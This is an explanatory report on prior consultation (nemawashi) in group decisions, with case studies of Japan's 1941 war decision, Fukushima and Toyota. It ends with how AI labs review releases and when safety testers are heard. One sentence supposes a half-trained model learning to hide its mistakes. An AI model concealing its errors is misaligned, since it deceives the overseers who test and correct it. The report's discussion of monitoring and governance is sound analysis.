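This is an inference, since the participants in these experiments read about each other's preferences or met as a group, and nobody consulted them one by one. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) uses a set-up much closer to nemawashi. A leader can talk to every member of the group, but the members can talk only to the leader, who has to gather the facts, combine them and decide. The task shows how much depends on the leader's questions, but it is meant to measure how well people lead and doesn't compare private conversations with an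 open meeting.

### Satisfied board members

Experienced decision-makers seem to have the same problem. In *Quality of group decisions by board members* (2021), Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. The board members worked in groups of three to choose a manager from three candidates. Of the 42 groups that reached a unanimous decision, only 8 chose the best candidate.

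The board members were nevertheless confident in their decisions and satisfied with the process, with average ratings of 5.0 and 5.5 on scales from 1 to 7. Neither rating had any noticeable relation to whether the group was right. Members were more satisfied if most of them had agreed from the beginning, and less satisfied the longer they talked. In real organisations nobody can look up the right answer, so managers tend to judge a decision process by how people feel about it afterwards, which would not have helped them identify the better decisions here.

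Coffeng and colleagues' figures also suggest that a lone supporter has less influence. In 16 of the groups, exactly one member had privately preferred the best candidate, and only 2 of those groups chose that candidate, compared with about 60% in the pilot experiment. The instructions and time limits may explain some of the difference. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told the students that each of them held facts the others lacked, and let them talk for 45 minutes before prompting them to finish. The board members had 15 minutes and weren't told that their information differed. Most company meetings are more like the board members' discussions.

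Half of the board members' groups followed a procedure designed to help. In some, each member had to speak for one candidate, and in the others, the group filled in a sheet of pros and cons. Three of these 21 groups chose the best candidate, compared with 5 of the 21 groups without a procedure, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the members who used a procedure believed they had weighed the pros and cons more carefully.

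More recent experiments have added a facilitator who draws people out. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 five-person groups to choose a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator encouraged everyone to speak and tracked the pros and cons, but had no information of its own about the cities. The groups shared more information as a result, but neither the AI nor a human facilitator significantly improved their decisions.

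Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, a study of 138 groups of three who discussed job candidates in an online chat. Their AI facilitator, which also didn't know the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too quickly. Of the 46 groups without the facilitator, 15 chose the best candidate, compared with 26 of 46 when the AI wrote to the whole group and 26 of 46 when it sent each member private messages.

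Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last dissenter in groups where two members already had the right answer. Everyone still talked in the same chat, so the private messages did not replace the group discussion. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why only one worked, but the devil's advocate is an obvious possible reason. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that groups have to discuss and think about their information both intensively and with little bias. Encouraging everyone to speak helps make the discussion more intensive, but people can still discount a new fact because it counts against their favourite.

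### Disagreement between colleagues

The people in these experiments had mostly just met and faced no consequences for upsetting each other. In *Attaining Decision Quality and Commitment From Dissent*, Dooley and Fryxell (1999) studied 86 teams that made strategic decisions in American hospitals. Dissent was more strongly linked to good decisions when team members saw each other as loyal, and to commitment when they saw each other as competent.

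A plausible explanation is that people consider the motive behind an objection. Colleagues will discount a finance director's argument against a new ward if they suspect it is meant to protect the finance budget. They are more likely to consider whether the argument is true if they trust the director's motives. Private conversations over several weeks might help build that trust, which would be a benefit of nemawashi that an hour-long laboratory experiment can't detect.

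Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are wary of this evidence because team members rated their disagreements and their decisions afterwards. Someone who believes that open debate leads to good decisions may remember more debate before the decisions that went well.

### Five people in a row

The order of the conversations matters even if everyone is honest and competent. Suppose a sponsor asks five people in turn whether a product is ready. Each has a private impression that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The sponsor tells each person what everyone before them answered, but not why. Each person weighs those answers sensibly against their own impression, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

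The first person simply reports an impression. The second agrees if their own impression is the same, and otherwise has one opinion on each side and tosses a coin. The chances after two conversations are:

- both answers right: 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.595
- both answers wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195
- one right and one wrong: 0.21

If the first two agree, the third person sees two answers on one side and has only one impression to set against them, so the third person goes along with the others whatever they privately think. So do the fourth and the fifth. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out, and the third and fourth people are in the same position as the first two were. The chance that the fifth person gives the right answer is therefore

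0.595 + 0.21 × 0.595 + 0.21² × 0.7 ≈ 0.751

Now suppose the sponsor asks the same five people without telling any of them what the others said, and goes with the majority. The chance that at least three of the five are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837

After the same number of conversations, the sponsor is right about 84% of the time if people answer independently, compared with 75% if they answer in sequence. Consulting more people widens the gap. The majority of nine independent answers is right 90% of the time, but the last person in a sequence is right at most about 75% of the time, however long the sequence is.

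The sequence also produces misleading agreement. All five people give the same answer 79% of the time, and about a quarter of those unanimous answers are wrong. When five people agree without knowing each other's answers, they are wrong less than 2% of the time. The final approver therefore learns very little from a sponsor's report that everyone agrees, unless the approver knows how the sponsor asked them.

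The result depends quite heavily on the assumption that people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. If they trust their own impression instead, the second person always reveals a new opinion, and the fifth is right about 82% of the time, only about two percentage points below the independent majority. If people also pass on their reasons, the gap disappears, because the fifth person then knows all five impressions and can weigh them as well as the sponsor can.

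If all five people relied on the same faulty test report, they will tend to make the same mistake, and asking them separately won't reveal it. Asking separately can even make the decision worse in a hidden profile, where each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the five is right only 30% of the time, their majority is right about 16% of the time. The three board members choosing between companies A and B would still buy the wrong one if they voted in sealed envelopes.

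### Asking for facts before preferences

Consultation is therefore most likely to improve a decision if the person in charge asks people separately, before anyone has announced a preference, and asks what they know as well as what they think. The person in charge should also keep their own preference private. Everyone then needs to see all the answers, including facts that only one person supplied, and discuss them before anyone starts collecting support. Asking separately stops people from copying each other, and discussing the answers together lets them find one that none of them could have found alone. If they still disagree, the final approver can decide.

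Drucker's version of nemawashi and Toyota's factory checklist both have some of this. The persuasion version has the private conversations but usually lacks the rest, because the sponsor already favours one answer and decides which facts the others hear.

No experiment has tested this whole procedure against an ordinary round of nemawashi. The board members' results show that sensible-looking procedures can make people feel more thorough without making them more accurate. The advice to gather facts before preferences has better support than most, because Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt tested that change and saw decisions improve, but their participants had no careers at stake and no boss waiting for the answer.

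## When does prior consultation suppress objections?

Someone who objects to a plan at work can lose a promotion or a colleague's goodwill. Consultation can therefore end in agreement even when somebody knows of a serious problem.

### Four ways to lose an objection

Suppose a hospital manager wants new software for ordering blood tests, but a night-shift laboratory technician knows that it can't flag urgent samples.

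The manager chooses whom to ask and what to pass on. If the manager talks only to the head of the laboratory, who works days, the problem may never come up. Even if the manager talks to the technician, the hospital's board may hear only that "the laboratory has some questions about training". The manager may honestly consider this a fair summary, since people who want a project to succeed tend to think the objections to it are minor.

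A private conversation also leaves no record. The technician explained the problem in a corridor in March, but by September nobody can show that the manager knew about it, and the manager may have forgotten.

The technician may also hear that the wards and the finance department already support the plan. Even a sensible person may then give up a correct opinion, as in the calculation with five people in a row. Others will keep quiet because they don't want to delay everyone.

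Finally, consulting many people can leave nobody responsible for the decision. If twelve people stamp the proposal, each may assume that someone else has checked what happens to urgent samples. If the system then fails, the manager can point out that every department agreed, and the departments can reply that it was the manager's project.

Three Japanese cases show how this works. People investigated them because all three ended badly, so the cases can't show how often consultation suppresses objections.

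### The decision for war in 1941

In his essay on Japanese decisions, which the Kaizen Institute has republished, Drucker cites Japan's 1941 decision to fight the United States as a fully documented example of the consensus process.

By that summer Japan had been at war in China for four years and was allied with Germany and Italy. When its troops occupied French Indochina, the United States broke off economic relations. The prime minister, Prince Fumimaro Konoye, wanted to negotiate, but the Americans expected Japan to withdraw its troops from China, and the army refused.

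*Memoirs of Prince Konoye* describes an audience with the Emperor on 5 September, the day before a formal conference on national policy. The Emperor noticed that the draft policy listed war preparations ahead of diplomacy, and wanted to question the chiefs of staff about this at the conference. Konoye suggested summoning them privately instead, and they came at once. The army's chief of staff, General Sugiyama, expected operations in the South Pacific to take about three months. The Emperor reminded him of his earlier promise that the fighting in China would last about one month. Sugiyama blamed the size of China's interior, but had no answer when the Emperor replied that the Pacific was boundless and asked how anyone could be sure of three months.

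At the conference the next morning, the president of the Privy Council also asked whether the policy put war first. The navy minister answered, and the chiefs of staff said nothing until the Emperor expressed regret at their silence. The navy's chief of staff then assured everyone that the chiefs considered diplomacy important. In Konoye's account, nobody mentioned the three months. The conference adopted the policy. According to the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records' *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, this meant preparing for war by about the end of October while negotiations continued.

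The navy had doubts too. On 12 October Konoye invited the foreign, war and navy ministers to his house to discuss whether to go to war. Beforehand, a senior navy official privately told the cabinet's chief secretary that the navy wanted to avoid war but could not say so openly, and that the navy minister, Koshiro Oikawa, would therefore leave the decision to Konoye, as prime minister. Oikawa did so at the meeting. Konoye said he would continue negotiating, but the war minister, Hideki Tojo, called this too hasty and refused any concession over the troops in China. The meeting ended after four hours without agreement.

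The navy's message was typical nemawashi, and Konoye learned from it what the navy thought. But Oikawa wouldn't raise the navy's objection in the meeting, so Tojo didn't have to answer it. The Japan Center for Asian Historical Records, summarising documents from the time, also reports that Oikawa gave no clear opinion and that Konoye called this a "complete avoidance of responsibility".

The navy had done something similar a year earlier. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Preparation to Tripartite Pact* quotes its vice-minister explaining why it had suddenly approved the alliance with Germany and Italy. He said the navy opposed the pact at heart and had no confidence in fighting the United States, but the political situation at home no longer allowed it to object. Konoye answered that the navy should leave politics alone and, if it lacked confidence, oppose the pact to the end.

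Objecting was also harder by October 1941 than in early September, because a doubter now had to overturn a policy that a conference in front of the Emperor had approved. Konoye writes that the September conference had set a point beyond which negotiations could not go, and Tojo insisted on keeping to its decision.

Konoye's cabinet resigned a few days later and Tojo became prime minister. In the last week of October the country's leaders reviewed the policy again, question by question. But ibiblio's *Appendix No 2*, a translation of their conclusions, shows that they left the Foreign Ministry and the high command to assess the outlook for the war in Europe, so the military helped to check the assumptions behind its own plan. An imperial conference formally decided on war on 1 December.

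Konoye, the head of the government, held one conference after another in 1941, and both he and the Emperor had doubts. This consultation failed because the people with doubts voiced them where nobody had to act on them. Konoye and his colleagues did, however, hide the early negotiations from lower-ranking officials because they feared opposition. When the news leaked, many of these officials, especially in the army, turned against the talks.

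Konoye wrote this account after losing office and had good reason to present himself as the man who tried to prevent the war. His role also differed from a company's final approver's, because the prime minister did not command the army. Franker meetings might not have stopped the war.

The case is also a poor match for the process Drucker described, in which people agree on the question before anyone mentions an answer. The September policy set a deadline for war preparations even though the army's chief of staff could not defend his estimate of how long the fighting would take.

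### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Three reactors suffered core damage, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), set up by Japan's parliament, interviewed 1,167 people and concluded that the disaster was "manmade". Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in the foreword that the fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture, including "our reflexive obedience" and "our groupism". He added that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same.

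Researchers had repeatedly warned that a tsunami could be higher than the plant's designers assumed in the 1960s. From 2006 the plant's operator, TEPCO, and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, knew that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut off all the electricity. They also knew that a wave higher than the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage a reactor core. TEPCO took no precautions and the agency didn't order any.

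The warnings had therefore reached the people in charge, but they went no further. TEPCO's managers held meetings about risks to the nuclear business but never listed a severe accident among them. The company explained that the plant department was supposed to deal with nuclear safety. The agency kept no records of its tsunami evaluations or of its instructions to reconsider the assumptions behind the plant's defences, so nobody outside could find out that there was a problem.

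The agency and the power companies consulted each other a great deal. Whenever the agency planned a new regulation, it asked the companies what they intended to do. It once told them they didn't need to consider a total loss of power because this was improbable, then asked them to write a report explaining why they didn't need to. The commission had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this after the agency failed to respond to several requests.

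People who lived near the plant had much less say. The commission received 10,633 replies to its survey of evacuated households, and fewer than 10% of these residents said anyone had told them a nuclear accident was possible. Another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, began reviewing its disaster guidelines in 2006 but feared that stricter precautions would alarm residents after so many assurances that nuclear power was safe. At Fukushima, the organisations that wanted to keep the reactors running consulted each other and left out the people who would suffer most from an accident. Although the researchers could publish their warnings, TEPCO could put off acting on them.

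Kurokawa's foreword attracted a lot of attention. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reported that the commission had singled out Japanese culture rather than any particular organisation, and Time described the underlying problem as "the suppression of dissent in favor of group harmony". One objection is that blaming culture excuses the people who made the decisions, because it is hard to hold a particular manager responsible if anyone brought up in Japan would have done the same.

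Obedience also doesn't explain well how TEPCO treated its regulator. The commission found that the company aggressively opposed new safety rules because they would interfere with running its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. Companies in any country can have those motives. TEPCO also postponed the deadline for its own earthquake safety review from June 2009 to January 2016 without asking anyone outside the company, and particular people must have approved the delay.

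Deference mattered more after the accident began. TEPCO's president failed to make clear to the prime minister's office whether the company wanted to withdraw all its workers or only some. The commission found no evidence of a plan for a complete withdrawal and blamed the confusion on TEPCO's habit of guessing what the government wanted.

The rest of the commission's summary is more critical than the foreword, naming TEPCO and the agency and describing their failure to act as negligence. The commission declined to blame the accident on one person because it thought replacing people would leave the system intact, including the rules and habits that let officials "leave no records in order to avoid responsibility". That is a good reason to reform the system, but the reform should also make it possible to find out who decided what.

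### Toyota's recalls

Toyota recalled more than ten million vehicles in 2009 and 2010. In some, a floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal, and in others the pedal was slow to spring back. In August 2009 a police officer, Mark Saylor, and members of his family died when their borrowed Lexus, fitted with the wrong mat, accelerated out of control.

Toyota then asked seven outsiders, led by a former US transportation secretary, to review how it handled quality and safety. The Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel's *A Road Forward* (2011) discusses nemawashi by name and concludes that Toyota had "arguably outgrown its ability to make decisions by consensus". The panel thought consensus took too long in a crisis and that the delays made Toyota look indifferent to safety.

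The panel also said that headquarters in Japan decided on recalls, even for cars sold in America. Toyota's North American companies, such as those for sales and engineering, each reported to Japan separately, and no single executive was in charge of them all.

Information often travelled from the regions to Japan but not on to other regions. In 2000 Toyota recalled a Lexus model in Britain because the driver's mat could interfere with the accelerator. The panel thought that with better communication the North American staff would probably have learned of this, and could have responded faster to later complaints about mats. Japanese drivers complained that the engine of the 2007 Camry was "knocking", and Toyota corrected the software in Japan in about August 2006. When American drivers later complained of "hesitation", Toyota was slow to realise that this was the same problem, and made the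 same change in America almost two years after the Japanese correction.

Toyota lets its workers stop the assembly line, but it was often defensive when outsiders complained. In 2007 US government investigators surveyed 1,986 owners of the Lexus ES-350, of whom 59 had experienced unintended acceleration. Several said the pedal had caught in the floor mat. Toyota recalled 55,000 mats, and its Washington office congratulated itself on saving more than $100 million by negotiating such a limited recall. The panel suspected that Toyota's philosophy contributed to this defensiveness. Employees who believe that the right process produces the right results may assume that a customer with a bad result has made a mistake.

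Reporters drew different lessons from the panel's work. The Los Angeles Times (2011) blamed a "top-down management style", while Insurance Journal's *Toyota Still Has Internal Problems to Fix, Says Commission* (2011) emphasised slow decisions by committee. Both can be right if managers at headquarters consult each other thoroughly and then tell everyone else what to do. Insurance Journal also linked the committees to panel member Brian O'Neill's remark that "when everyone is responsible, no one is accountable." In the panel's own text, the saying refers to the lack of a senior executive responsible for safety, although a committee decision can also leave no one accountable.

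Toyota's consultation mainly excluded people who knew something useful. However, the panel did not investigate individual recalls, so it can't show that nemawashi delayed any particular one. The early complaints were also hard to interpret. In 2002, that year's Camry had 18 complaints about speed control and 8,463 insurance claims for crash damage per 100,000 insured vehicle-years. Government investigators closed most of their eight inquiries without finding a cause. By the time the panel reported, North American executives were taking part in decisions about recalls in their region, but Toyota's new board was made up entirely of executives from the parent company in Japan.

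### Does privacy protect people who disagree?

Defenders of nemawashi usually argue that people speak more honestly in private. Japan Intercultural Consulting's *When you want them to do nemawashi* suggests explaining to foreign colleagues that small groups allow "more frank and vigorous discussion" than a full meeting. For example, a junior engineer may be willing to contradict a director over coffee, but never in front of twenty people.

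The events of 1941 partly support this. Sugiyama could not defend his estimate in a private audience, and the navy admitted only in private that it wanted to avoid war. If Konoye had relied only on formal meetings, he would have known less about both.

But although a private conversation can protect the person who objects, the objection may never reach the formal meeting. Konoye knew the navy's opinion but couldn't get Oikawa to repeat it in front of Tojo. How well the speaker is protected also depends on who is listening. If the junior engineer confides in the sponsor, the person who most wants the plan to succeed learns who opposes it, and may also decide on the engineer's next promotion. And because a private refusal is easy to take back, the sponsor may talk someone out of a sound objection.

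Japan Intercultural Consulting acknowledges that the Western habit of presenting ideas in the meeting itself lets everyone see how the group reaches its decision. Its claim about frankness is plausible, but it is a consultancy's advice, and none of the experiments on group decisions compared what junior staff say in private with what they say in front of their superiors.

A company can keep some of both advantages by passing objections on anonymously. Whoever hears an objection writes it down and checks the wording with the person who made it before passing it on. This works less well in a small team, where everyone may guess who ran the test behind an objection.

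### Telling consultation from preselling

Drucker considered it a strength of the Japanese process that "everybody has been presold" by the time of the decision. Preselling is the aim of the persuasion version of nemawashi. It becomes dangerous when the final approver treats the resulting agreement as evidence that the answer is right.

A final approver can check whether the sponsor is still willing to give up the plan by asking, before the conversations start, what new information would make the sponsor drop it. If the sponsor can't think of any, the conversations will be preselling.

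Someone other than the sponsor should be able to add people to the consultation list. The list should include those who would notice a problem first or suffer most from it, even if they work in another country or outside the organisation. Those consulted should give their views before they hear who supports the plan.

Serious objections should reach the final approver in the objector's own words. Under *recorded dissent*, the approver must also answer them in writing before going ahead. This procedure would have forced Oikawa either to state the navy's objection or to drop it. He might have dropped it, so the procedure works only if people can object without ruining their careers. It also needs one identifiable person with the authority to stop the plan, and Japan had no such person in 1941.

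Even with all of this in place, a company needs to check that people are still speaking up. The Toyota panel recommended learning from the Four Seasons hotels, where managers go through a "Glitch Report" of errors every morning. Visiting executives from head office sometimes criticise a hotel for reporting too few glitches, since a low number may mean staff aren't paying attention to guests' problems. A company could be equally suspicious of a year of consultations without an objection. It should also worry if people raised plenty of objections but none of them changed a plan.

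## How do AI labs decide on a release, and when are safety staff asked?

Several AI labs have published procedures that show who advises on a release, who decides and who can stop it. These procedures are weaker evidence of what happens when a tester objects a week before the launch, because a company can consult everyone its rules name and still ignore their advice.

### From training to release

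In pre-training, a model first learns from a huge quantity of text and other data. In post-training, the lab then teaches it to follow instructions and complete tasks, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the lab rewards the good ones. Staff test the model along the way, and employees often start using it within the company (*internal deployment*) before customers do.

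OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training the model or decide not to release it.

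Safety staff first get involved during research. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and monitors what they do, because it doesn't yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm on its own at this stage. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a set of answers for the OECD, also describes assessing risks throughout pre-training, post-training and product development.

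In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation during training too, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about how risky something is, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

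Having testers examine a model during training would be an early form of prior consultation. If a tester finds that a half-trained model has learned to hide its mistakes, the researchers can still change the training. Once training is over, the tester can usually get only a filter, a restriction on who may use the model, or a delay.

The next review comes before employees use the model for ordinary work, when it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. Staff first test how the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal deployment of a model called Astra.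 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model the company placed in its highest risk level for cybersecurity. Earlier models apparently did not have to pass the same evaluation, although OpenAI's rules already required some safeguards before large-scale internal use of models with strong hacking abilities.

Before a public release, OpenAI's staff run more evaluations, attack the safeguards with automated tools and review the alarms the model set off during internal use. Outside testers examine the most capable models. OpenAI then publishes the main results in a document called a system card, and after the launch its investigators look for misuse.

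### When is it too late to object?

Labs don't usually say when they become committed to a release, and that point differs depending on the objection. A tester who thinks a model should not have access to the company's source code needs to say so before internal deployment. Raising this objection at the public release review is late, even if the launch is still two months away. A tester who thinks the public version needs a better filter has more time.

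For most objections to a public release, a lab is probably committed once executives promise a date to customers, partners or investors. Suppose safety tests take four weeks, repairing a serious fault takes six, and testing the repaired model takes two. If the lab announces a launch eight weeks away and starts testing the same day, testers who find a fault at the end of week four won't have a repaired model until week ten and can't confirm the repair until week twelve. The lab should have started testing four weeks earlier or waited for the first results before announcing a date.

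Even if the company consults its safety staff every day of those eight weeks, it may have asked them too late. Staff could also have spent a year on other questions, such as how to build a filter for the launch, without anyone asking them about the launch itself. To judge whether a lab asked in time, an outsider would need to know when executives chose the date, when the tests began and how long repairs normally take, but labs seldom publish all three.

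### OpenAI's advisers and its final approver

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of who decides on a release. It contains the company's rules for risks of severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The rules cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

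eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting them. OpenAI nevertheless used the existing risk levels to classify Astra in September. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well.

Under the April 2025 version, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group either decides whether the model has reached one of the risk levels or asks for a closer study, for instance by outside experts.

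If the model has reached a level, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend the release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions. Work on safeguards can begin before this formal finding if the model looks likely to reach a level.

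The safety group sends its recommendation to OpenAI Leadership, the rules' term for the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which has no veto and, in the words of the rules, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

This is close to the "consensus with qualification" that Eisenhardt found at the fast computer firms. The group's chair settles disagreements within the group and the chief executive makes the final decision, so one member can't stall a launch. But Eisenhardt studied how quickly executives chose products, and a bad choice at a computer firm didn't endanger thousands of people outside it, as a bad AI release could.

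Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A member who keeps recommending delays relies on the executives whose launches would be delayed to reappoint them. This gives members a motive to hold back, though nobody has shown that they do so for this reason.

The group also aims to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing severe risks. This should prevent needless delays, but it may also make launching with one more filter easier to recommend than not launching.

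The board oversees the chief executive. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The 2025 rules allow the board to reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the model was below the company's risk thresholds.

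These formal powers are strong, but the 2025 rules give the committee "visibility into processes" and let it review decisions without requiring it to approve each release. Its members can act on an objection only if they hear about it in time, and the people best placed to tell them may be the executives who overruled it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for releases to be delayed, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped one.

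### What goes into the record

OpenAI promises to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, although the company may withhold highly sensitive details. Both measures are an improvement on informal, unrecorded discussion.

The rules don't require the group to record a minority opinion or the chief executive to answer one. Suppose most of the group thinks a biological safeguard is good enough, but the member who tested it disagrees. The group could record the majority's reasoning accurately and leave out the tester's. An executive who later read the file would see a recommendation to launch and might reasonably assume that everybody agreed.

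In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers a wider range of harm, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than a billion dollars. For each model it covers, OpenAI documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. In doing so, it draws on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts.

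The second part is useful because it makes the company think about what would change its mind. But OpenAI writes the document to justify accepting a risk, so people may consider that question only after they have made their decision. The document is also the company's own statement, and it isn't guaranteed to include the views of testers who disagree.

Some objections never reach this procedure. For example, OpenAI handles political persuasion under separate policies because it doesn't meet the company's definition of a severe risk. An update to an existing model needs a new review only if it could plausibly reach a risk level that earlier safeguards don't cover. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the rules apply in unclear cases, but only after someone notices that the case is unclear.

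The rules also let OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, announce the change, establish that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. A safety tester may therefore have to show both that a model is dangerous and that it adds to the danger from models already available.

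### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and argued that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

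An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

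Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams were responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness, stayed at the company to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

The change followed a larger one. In July, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

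The Next Web also gives a case for spreading safety work across teams. People can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, while specialists who work beside the engineers can influence a model while it is being developed. This early influence is the main advantage of asking early. For example, a biologist who hears about a new training method over lunch can object months before there is a report for the Safety Advisory Group.

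The same biologist may find it harder to oppose a launch that their own colleagues and manager have worked on for a year. Separate specialists may also miss a danger that only appears when they combine what they know, as in a hidden profile. For example, the cybersecurity lead may know that a model can get around access controls, and the biology lead may know that one database is safe only because of its access controls. Jain can put the two facts together if both reach her. An organisation chart can't show whether such facts reach her, and nobody has published a comparison of how OpenAI handled warnings before and after the change.

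### Three other labs

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have also published procedures. Labs revise these documents often, so each description below applies to a specific dated version. For example, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but the table shows the policy as it stood in May 2025.

| Lab and version | Who advises | Who decides | Who can stop a release | Is dissent recorded? |
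|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The same person; the board can reverse the decision | The group's reasoning is; no rule covers minority opinions |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff who write the risk reports; internal and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people | Staff feedback goes to the board; no rule requires an answer |
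| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | The same body, by rejecting the safety case | No rule |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams; reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | The same team | No rule |

Unlike OpenAI's rules, Anthropic's 2025 policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy, to send the board any decision to go ahead before acting on it. They had to include the underlying report and any feedback from staff and outside experts. The same papers went to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. A tester's criticism could thus reach people who had not made the decision, although nobody had to reply to it.

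The policy was less firm about when to ask. Anthropic would normally seek feedback on the report and the two executives' conclusions to improve its methods later. On high-stakes issues, the executives would "likely" seek it before deciding. So in ordinary cases an expert might comment only after the decision, like the students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment who could discuss their goal only after it was set.

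Google DeepMind's reviewers examine a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level, the company's term for the point where a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company makes such a model generally available only after a governance body accepts the case. The company's September 2025 rules extended these reviews to some large-scale internal deployments. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or demand further safeguards.

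In all four procedures, someone examines safety evidence before a covered model is released, but the people who ran the tests can't stop the release themselves. That isn't necessarily a defect, because a tester who knows one danger well may know little about the others, and the NHS teams showed that giving every member a veto can encourage delay. But a tester's influence then depends on whether the people higher up hear the objection and take it seriously.

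### How good are the written rules?

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues published scores for the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance, which includes how a company makes decisions and who can challenge them.

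Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52%. Companies could therefore improve considerably by copying competitors, for example by sending staff feedback to the board, as Anthropic promised to do. Almost all the companies also failed to specify the level of capability at which they would pause development. Without such a level, a safety tester who wants a pause has to argue about where the limit should be and whether the model has passed it, probably while a launch is approaching.

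These scores measure written rules, and a lab may listen to its testers more or less carefully than its rules suggest. Some of the frameworks have also changed since the assessment. A low score still matters, because outsiders can't easily hold a company to a procedure it hasn't written down.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures these reviews happen. The company can choose who advises and who decides.

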